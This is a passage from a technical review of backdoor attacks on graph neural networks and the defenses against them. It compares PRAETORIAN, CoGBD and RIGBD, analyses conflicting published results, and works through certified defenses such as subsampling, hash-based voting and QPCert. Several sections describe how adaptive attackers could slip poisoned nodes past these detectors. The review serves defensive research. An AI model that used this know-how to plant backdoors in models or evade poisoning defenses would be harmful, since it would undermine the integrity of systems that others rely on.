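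The published weighting formula has the wrong sign. At $\tau = 0.5$, it gives a node whose error is two standard deviations above the average a suspicion score of 0.02, but according to the text the score should be 0.98. The working code presumably drops the minus sign.

CoGBD treats poorly reconstructed nodes as suspicious, while PRAETORIAN treats easily reconstructed ones as suspicious, yet both report finding most of the triggers in the same attacks. Their different error measures can explain this. Suppose a trigger node with features $(60, 60, 30)$ is reconstructed as $(5, 5, 3)$. PRAETORIAN uses cosine similarity, which is 0.998 here, so it counts the reconstruction as almost perfect. CoGBD uses squared error, which is 6,779, so it counts the same reconstruction as very poor.

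Pan and colleagues report that CoGBD found 80% of the 40 poisoned nodes and 71% of the 120 trigger nodes in the UGBA attack on Cora, or 117 nodes in total. The default quota of 3% would flag only about 69 nodes in the poisoned training graph, so they must have used a higher quota there. A defender who doesn't know the size of the attack cannot set the quota to match it. On OGB-arxiv, the quota is about 4,100 nodes and the attack involves 2,260, so at least 45% of the flagged nodes are clean. Adjusting the strength of unlearning limits the harm, raising clean accuracy under GTA from 60.5% to 65.1%.

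### Triggers with no link to remove

SPEAR defeated every older defense on at least one dataset. The table shows its success rates (%) in the tests by Pan and colleagues.

| Defense | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 92.8 | 100 | 96.6 |
| Similarity pruning | 99.6 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.9 |
| Outlier detection | 99.4 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 72.6 |
| GNNGuard | 52.6 | 70.1 | 44.9 | 97.5 |
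| Anti-backdoor learning | 97.1 | 93.1 | 20.0 | 95.1 |
| RIGBD | 62.3 | 90.0 | 99.99 | 96.6 |
| CoGBD | 0.0 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Pan and colleagues also investigated why RIGBD fails by deleting links around SPEAR's poisoned nodes one at a time. The predictions changed no more than they did for clean nodes.

Yang and colleagues did not test PRAETORIAN against SPEAR, and neither of the defense's scores seems suited to detecting the attack. A poisoned node with altered features should be harder to predict from its neighbors, which lowers its internal-correlation score. The trigger also acts mainly on the node that carries it, while the external-influence score measures changes in that node's neighbors.

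### Two teams, one defense, different results

Both teams tested RIGBD against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA on the same datasets, using three-node triggers, a two-layer GCN and an 80/20 split of the nodes, and averaged five runs. The table compares the attack success rates they measured under RIGBD, in percent.

| | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned nodes, PRAETORIAN paper | 10 | 40 | 160 | 565 |
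| Poisoned nodes, CoGBD paper | 40 | 160 | 160 | 565 |
| GTA, PRAETORIAN paper | 57.7 | 77.9 | 44.7 | 94.6 |
| GTA, CoGBD paper | 9.7 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UGBA, PRAETORIAN paper | 92.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UGBA, CoGBD paper | 13.2 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DPGBA, PRAETORIAN paper | 75.5 | 95.9 | 85.7 | 61.5 |
| DPGBA, CoGBD paper | 12.4 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 0.0 |

The PRAETORIAN paper reports an average attack success rate of 65% against RIGBD, while the CoGBD paper reports 5%. Zhang and colleagues, who designed RIGBD, had reported at most 0.34%. Sui and colleagues measured 11 to 13% for the DPGBA attack when they compared RIGBD with their own defense.

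Without a defense, each of these attacks succeeded more than 91% of the time in both papers, so a difference in attack strength is unlikely to explain the gaps. The number of poisoned nodes might explain some of the gap on Cora and PubMed, where Yang and colleagues poisoned a quarter as many nodes as Pan and colleagues. It cannot explain the gaps on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, where both poisoned the same number. Zhang and colleagues reported that RIGBD worked on Cora with as few as 10 poisoned nodes.

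Yang and colleagues tried to find out why RIGBD fails. With UGBA, they reduced the poisoned nodes from 40 to 10 and a pruning threshold from 0.5 to 0.1, and the attack's success rate under RIGBD rose from 0.44% to 92.44%. They changed both settings at once, so the test doesn't show which change caused the increase. They suggest that RIGBD fails against large attacks because dense triggers have spare links, but the attack that defeated it in this test was the smaller one.

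Extra links between a trigger and its target should not help an attack much against RIGBD. If a trigger has three links to its target and the defender deletes each link with 50% probability, all three disappear in one round out of eight. Over RIGBD's default 20 rounds, this happens at least once for 93% of poisoned nodes. According to Yang and colleagues, GTA on OGB-arxiv acts through a single trigger node per target, yet it had one of the highest success rates under RIGBD.

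The averages may also hide complete failures in some runs. RIGBD stops flagging nodes after two in a row with other labels, so a poor ranking at the top of the list can leave most of the attack in place. DPGBA's 75.48% on Cora is exactly four fifths of its 94.35% without a defense, which is the average that would result if RIGBD failed completely in four runs and succeeded completely in one. A reader cannot confirm this without the spread over runs.

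The PRAETORIAN and CoGBD papers also report conflicting results for the other defenses, even with equal numbers of poisoned nodes. On Flickr, UGBA succeeded against GNNGuard 97.8% of the time in the PRAETORIAN paper and never in the CoGBD paper. On OGB-arxiv, DPGBA succeeded against pruning 90.9% of the time in the PRAETORIAN paper and 0.2% in the CoGBD paper. The CoGBD paper doesn't always report better results for older defenses. On PubMed, DPGBA succeeded against GNNGuard 96.1% of the time in the CoGBD paper and 12.9% in the PRAETORIAN paper, though the two used different numbers of poisoned nodes.

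Papers also report different accuracies for the same defense against the same attack. With outlier detection against GTA on OGB-arxiv, the model was 38.9% accurate in the PRAETORIAN paper and 66.9% accurate in the CoGBD paper. Differences in how the attacks and defenses were tuned probably account for much of this gap, so neither paper's ranking of the older defenses is reliable.

### How strong is the homophily signal?

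CoGBD relies on the theorem by Pan and colleagues that every effective attack makes poisoned nodes less similar to their neighbors, on average, than clean nodes are. The proof assumes that the average similarity of clean nodes is at least the average for the whole graph. If the graph contains only clean and poisoned nodes, as it does under SPEAR, this implies that clean nodes are on average at least as similar to their neighbors as poisoned nodes are. The proof therefore assumes the theorem's conclusion except for ruling out a tie, which requires further assumptions, such as that a feature favoring the target class disagrees with the neighborhood on average.

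The argument has to rest on measurements. The table shows how much lower average similarity was for poisoned nodes than for clean ones, calculated from figures Pan and colleagues report.

| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| UGBA | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| DPGBA | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SPEAR | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

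The gap always has the predicted sign, but it is mostly small on Cora and Flickr. Pan and colleagues don't report how much similarity varies among clean nodes. It probably varies by much more than 0.05, so a defender probably could not identify individual poisoned nodes by similarity alone.

CoGBD's results suggest that it relies on more than this signal. It found all of SPEAR's poisoned nodes on Flickr, where the gap is 0.01. On OGB-arxiv, where the gap is 0.73, removing the term that compares a node with its neighborhood left SPEAR's success rate at zero but let DPGBA succeed 79% of the time and UGBA 54%. The three terms together work well against these four attacks, but the theorem does not explain why.

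### Attackers who know the defense

Yang and colleagues tested five adaptive attacks on PRAETORIAN. The hardest to detect uses a single trigger node, so no other trigger nodes can help predict it. It also attaches triggers only to training nodes already in the target class, so removing a trigger barely changes the model's predictions for those nodes. Yang and colleagues found no public code for two published clean-label attacks, so they adapted UGBA and DPGBA instead. The table shows attack success rates (%) before and after the defense.

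| Attack | 10 poisoned nodes | 40 poisoned nodes | 160 poisoned nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPGBA variant | 53.7 → 18.1 | 67.0 → 0.4 | 81.2 → 0.0 |
| UGBA variant | 92.2 → 6.8 | 93.7 → 0.4 | 93.1 → 0.3 |
| Both combined | 21.6 → 13.9 | 31.7 → 6.9 | 49.0 → 0.6 |

The highest attack success rate after the defense was 18.1%, in a test where PRAETORIAN found only 28% of the poisoned nodes. Attacks that poisoned more nodes were easier to detect. Some of the 18.1% may not come from a backdoor, since Zhang and colleagues found that DPGBA's usual triggers succeeded on 34.7% of Cora targets even on a model trained without triggers. Neither 2026 paper tested BA-Logic, which uses no false labels and trains its triggers to dominate the prediction.

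In the random disruption attack, the attacker adds heavy noise to the features of random triggers, which makes the trigger nodes hard to predict from one another, and links every trigger node to the target. This attack can beat PRAETORIAN, but on Cora, an 80% success rate took at least 80 poisoned nodes or a very large trigger, and clean accuracy fell by at least 10 points. Yang and colleagues report the Cora result in the paper's summary, but accuracy fell much less on PubMed. There, 640 poisoned nodes or triggers of about 50 nodes were enough, and the loss was as little as 2 points, which a victim might not notice. Yang and colleagues argue that checking how many links each node has would expose an attack this large, but they did not test this.

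An attacker who trained DPGBA's generator against a copy of the defense's own model got two of the three nodes in each trigger past the initial detection. The defense still caught the triggers by spreading the remaining node's score along the links, and the attack's success rate fell from 98.1% to zero. But the defended model was only 68.1% accurate on clean nodes, compared with about 83% for a model trained on a clean graph, so an attacker who only wanted to make the model unreliable would have succeeded.

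PRAETORIAN stopped the other two attacks. One used weakened triggers in training and full-strength ones at test time, and PRAETORIAN cut its average success rate from 85.3% to zero. The other used several target classes, and its success rate fell to 2.2% or less. PRAETORIAN ignores any label that fewer than five flagged nodes share, so an attacker could try to stay below that limit by spreading 160 poisoned nodes over all 40 classes of OGB-arxiv. However, four examples per class might not be enough to plant a working backdoor.

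Pan and colleagues varied the number of poisoned nodes and the size of the triggers but did not test an attacker who knows how CoGBD works. Such an attacker could train SPEAR's feature values to stay close to the target's neighborhood, much as UGBA's attacker does with trigger nodes.

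## What protection can be proved?

PRAETORIAN and CoGBD kept nearly every attack in their own tests to a low success rate, but tests can cover only attacks that someone has built. A certificate is a proof that no attack up to a stated size can change a prediction, whatever trigger the attacker chooses. The size may be a number of nodes or links, or the amount by which features change.

### Covering both halves of the attack

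A backdoor attacker changes the training data and later the test input, and most certificates cover only one of these steps.

A test-time certificate guarantees that an already trained model's prediction for an input stays the same when an attacker adds any trigger up to a certain size. This holds even if the model has a backdoor, so a certificate that covered large triggers would stop the backdoor from working. But it preserves whatever the model predicts without a trigger, including any mistakes caused by poisoned training. In the 2020 tests on Twitter, for instance, the backdoored model classified more fake accounts as genuine than a clean model did, even without a trigger.

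A training-time certificate guarantees that the prediction for an unchanged input stays the same if an attacker alters the training data by no more than a set amount. It does not apply once the attacker also adds a trigger to the input, so a full guarantee against backdoors has to cover both changes together.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) compares 15 earlier certificates. Only three cover backdoors, and none of these applies to node classification. The only one of the 15 that does apply to node classification covers nodes that an attacker adds during training, but no changes at test time.

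### Hiding most of the links

Zhang and colleagues tested a test-time certificate against their own 2020 attack on graph classification. The method, randomized subsampling, treats a graph as a list of all its node pairs, each linked or unlinked:

1. The defender makes 100 copies of the graph. Each copy keeps a random 10% of the node pairs as they are and removes any links between the others.
2. The GNN classifies every copy.
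3. The defender returns the label that most copies received.

A small trigger changes few pairs, so most copies contain none of the changes and keep their labels. If the graph has $s$ pairs, each copy keeps $z$ of them and the attacker changes $R$, the share of copies that miss every change is

$$q = \binom{s-R}{z} \Big/ \binom{s}{z}$$

In the worst case, all the other copies switch to another label. If the winning label had a share $p$ of the copies before the attack, it keeps at least $p - (1 - q)$, which is a majority when $q > 1.5 - p$.

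The average Twitter graph has 63 nodes, which form 1,953 pairs, and each copy keeps 196 of them. If all 100 copies agree, the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p$, the winning label's share of all possible copies, is at least 0.933. A three-node trigger changes at most three pairs, and 73% of copies keep none of them. The winning label therefore retains at least 66% of copies, so the prediction is safe. A four-node trigger can change six pairs, and only 53% of copies keep none of them. The guaranteed share falls to 46%, which is no longer a majority, so the prediction can't be proved safe.

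The next table applies the same calculation to other settings. It shows the largest trigger that the certificate could cover on a 63-node graph if all 100 copies agreed.

| Share of pairs kept | Pairs in each copy | Largest trigger covered |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 977 | None |
| 20% | 391 | 2 nodes |
| 10% | 196 | 3 nodes |
| 5% | 98 | 5 nodes |
| 1% | 20 | 10 nodes |

The default trigger on Twitter has 13 nodes, so none of these settings covers it. Hiding more pairs raises the limit, but a copy with 20 pairs has only about ten links for the GNN to use. Zhang and colleagues report that every certified size on Twitter was below 10% of the average graph's nodes, which is consistent with the limit of three nodes at their default setting.

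Subsampling still weakened some attacks that were too large for the proof to cover. With the 13-node trigger (20% of the average graph), it lowered the attack success rate by 0.39 and accuracy by 0.02. Elsewhere the paper gives the defended model's success rate as 0.35, which would be a drop of 0.47, so the exact effect is uncertain. The success rate probably fell because each copy keeps only about 4 of the roughly 38 links that this trigger changes. With a 19-node trigger (30% of the average graph), the success rate fell by less than 0.01.

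The defender also has to train the GNN on subsampled graphs. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on whole graphs, the smoothed model's clean accuracy was 0.48, no better than guessing between two classes, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time. Using more than ten copies made little difference to the measured results, but the proof needs many more. Ten copies that all agree show only that $p$ is at least 0.50, which is too low to certify a prediction against even one changed pair.

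The certificate covers only changes to links. It does not protect against an attacker who also edits node features, unless the GNN computes those features from the links, as it did here.

### Splitting the graph and voting

Yang and colleagues, who attacked federated training with Opt-GDBA, developed a test-time certificate that covers features as well as links and does not depend on chance. A hash function turns each node's index into a fixed number, which the defender uses to assign the node to one of, say, 50 groups. The defender assigns each link to a group in the same way, using the indices of its two nodes. The defender then makes one copy of the graph for each group, keeping every node but only that group's links and features, with all other features set to zero. The GNN classifies the 50 copies, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

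Each link and each node's features belong to exactly one group, so changing one of them can change at most one vote. If the winning label has $n_y$ votes and the runner-up has $n_z$, the prediction is safe against any

$$m \leq \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z + b - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where $b$ is 1 if the winning label would also win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the vote is 38 to 9, with three votes for other labels. The formula gives 14. If a trigger moves 14 votes from the winner to the runner-up, the winner still leads 24 to 23. If it moves 15, the runner-up wins 24 to 23. A four-node trigger can alter four nodes' features and six links, which is ten changes, so the prediction is guaranteed against any four-node trigger. A five-node trigger can make 15 changes, one more than the guarantee allows. Even a unanimous vote among 50 groups guarantees the prediction against at most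 25 changes, fewer than the roughly 38 links that the 13-node Twitter trigger changes.

Yang and colleagues prove that the guarantee is the largest possible without more information about the classifier. It also holds for any trained model, however many clients poisoned it.

Its practical value depends on how well the GNN classifies such small fragments. On Bitcoin, the defense correctly classified 44% of clean test graphs and certified them against 13 changes when it used 30 groups, and 58% when it used 50. The undefended model's accuracy without an attack was 73%. Both certified results are weak, because the Bitcoin test set is split evenly between two classes, so a classifier that gave every graph the same label would be correct on about half of them, with a unanimous vote each time.

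The average Bitcoin graph has about 12 nodes and 21 links. When these are divided among 50 groups, about half of the groups get neither links nor features. The GNN can tell the copies for those groups apart only by their number of nodes, so many of the votes carry almost no information about the transaction.

Yang and colleagues tried to improve the votes by training the model further on fragments of the honest clients' graphs. This clearly raised certified accuracy on Bitcoin, MUTAG and PROTEINS, whose graphs are small or sparse. It lowered certified accuracy on DD, COLLAB and RDT-M5K, possibly because a fragment of a large, dense graph differs too much from the whole.

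They also ran the defense on test graphs on which Opt-GDBA had succeeded. The vote never returned the target class, and it gave the correct label for 92 to 100% of the graphs, depending on the dataset. They call the absence of target-class votes a certified backdoor accuracy of zero, but it measures only one attack, whose triggers were not designed to survive the splitting. An attacker who trained triggers on the fragments might do better against graphs where the vote is close.

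The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who add nodes. Every copy contains all the graph's nodes, so an added node appears in all 50 copies and could in principle change every vote. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to *BadImplant*, which attaches new nodes instead of rewiring existing ones.

Voting can also protect training. The defender splits the training examples into groups and trains a separate classifier on each, so one poisoned example can change only one vote. The certificates of this kind in Gosch and colleagues' comparison cover neither triggers at test time nor node classification. In node classification, message passing carries one altered node's features into its neighbors' vectors, which makes the examples harder to separate.

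### Certifying the training as well

Gosch and colleagues' certificate, QPCert, covers simultaneous changes to features in the training graph and the test node. This is difficult mainly because poisoned data changes the trained model, and nobody can retrain it on every possible poisoned graph.

They get around this by analyzing an idealized GNN with infinitely wide layers. Training such a network gives the same predictions as training a support vector machine (SVM), a much simpler classifier. With two classes, its score for a test node $t$ is

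$$f(t) = \sum_{i} y_i\, \alpha_i\, Q_{ti}$$

The sum runs over the labeled nodes, whose labels $y_i$ are 1 or −1. Training determines the weight $\alpha_i$, which controls how much node $i$ counts. $Q_{ti}$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on node $i$ affects the output for node $t$. It can be calculated from the features and links. The sign of the score gives the predicted class.

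The defender states which nodes the attacker might control and how far their features can change. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Find the lowest and highest value that each $Q$ can take under those changes. For a backdoor, these ranges also allow for changes to the test node's own features.
2. Write the SVM's training as a set of conditions that the weights $\alpha$ must satisfy.
3. Use an optimization solver to find the score closest to flipping that fits all the ranges and conditions. If its sign matches the original prediction, no allowed attack can change the label.

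Suppose two labeled nodes have opposite labels, weights of 0.5 each, and kernel values of 0.9 and 0.3. The score is $0.45 - 0.15 = 0.3$. If the attacker can move each kernel value by at most 0.2, the lowest score is $0.35 - 0.25 = 0.1$, so the prediction cannot flip. If they can move each by 0.4, the score can fall to −0.1, which flips the prediction. The real calculation also accounts for changes in the weights, because the attacker's edits affect training.

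Small edits add up when there are many features. Gosch and colleagues used 384 numbers to describe each paper's abstract. Suppose all the features of two nodes are 0.05 or −0.05, so the dot product of either node's feature vector with itself is 0.96. If the attacker can change every feature of both nodes by 0.01, the bound on the change in the two vectors' dot product is 0.42.

QPCert certified some predictions even when the attacker could alter every labeled node, as long as the changes were small. A certificate against unlimited changes could not certify any predictions in that case. GNNs had higher certified accuracy than a network that ignores the links. Among the GNNs, GIN and GraphSAGE, which add up neighbors' vectors in these tests, had the lowest certified accuracy.

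On artificial graphs with more links per node, a GCN had higher certified accuracy against small feature changes but much lower certified accuracy against large ones. Gosch and colleagues warn that comparisons between architectures also reflect how tight the bounds are for each one. QPCert bounds each kernel value separately, but one edit changes many of them together, so the worst case it assumes may be impossible. When the researchers ran an actual attack, its results were close to the certified limits for small changes but not for large ones.

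The method has several other limits:

- It covers bounded changes to features, but not false labels, new links or added nodes. That excludes GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and SPEAR. Clean-label feature triggers are closer to what it covers, but copying another node's largest values could easily exceed a small limit.
- The exact guarantee is for infinitely wide networks, and all the experiments used the SVM instead of a trained GNN. For a network whose narrowest layer has $h$ units, the outputs differ by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $\ln h / \sqrt{h}$, with high probability. Going from 64 units to 1,024 shrinks this only by a factor of 2.4.
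- Each architecture needs its own kernel. Gosch and colleagues provide them for GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and a few others, but not for GAT.
- With $m$ labeled nodes and two classes, the solver handles $(m+1)^2 + 5m$ variables, of which $2m$ can only be 0 or 1. The tests on real graphs used 10 or 20 labeled nodes per class. For two classes with 10 each, that is 541 variables. With 10,000 labeled nodes, it would be about 100 million.
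- A defender who has verified few nodes must assume that any of the others could be malicious, which makes the result too pessimistic if the attacker controls only a handful.

### Smoothing without a proof

Pan and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, the family of methods that includes subsampling, as an ordinary defense in their CoGBD experiments. Their version drops half of the links at random, repeats this many times and combines the predictions. The table shows the attack success rates (%) with this defense. Without a defense, every attack succeeded at least 92% of the time.

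| Attack | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 53.0 | 52.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| UGBA | 49.3 | 50.6 | 27.4 | 27.1 |
| DPGBA | 51.7 | 64.6 | 97.3 | 47.0 |
| SPEAR | 85.6 | 87.1 | 96.8 | 83.3 |

Many of the rates for the three attacks that add trigger nodes are close to 50%, perhaps because a trigger attached by one link survives in about half of the copies and leaves the vote nearly even. The 2020 certificate would not prove any protection at this setting, since even one added link affects half of the copies. Smoothing also lowered clean accuracy on Cora by 5 to 8 points.

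SPEAR's success rate fell by only 3 to 13 points because its trigger is in the target's own features, which dropping links doesn't change. A defender could instead hide features at random in each copy. SPEAR changes about 29 features (2%) on Cora, and most copies would miss all 29 only if each copy kept less than 2.4% of the target's features, or about 34 of 1,433 possible words. The prediction would then depend almost entirely on the target's neighbors.
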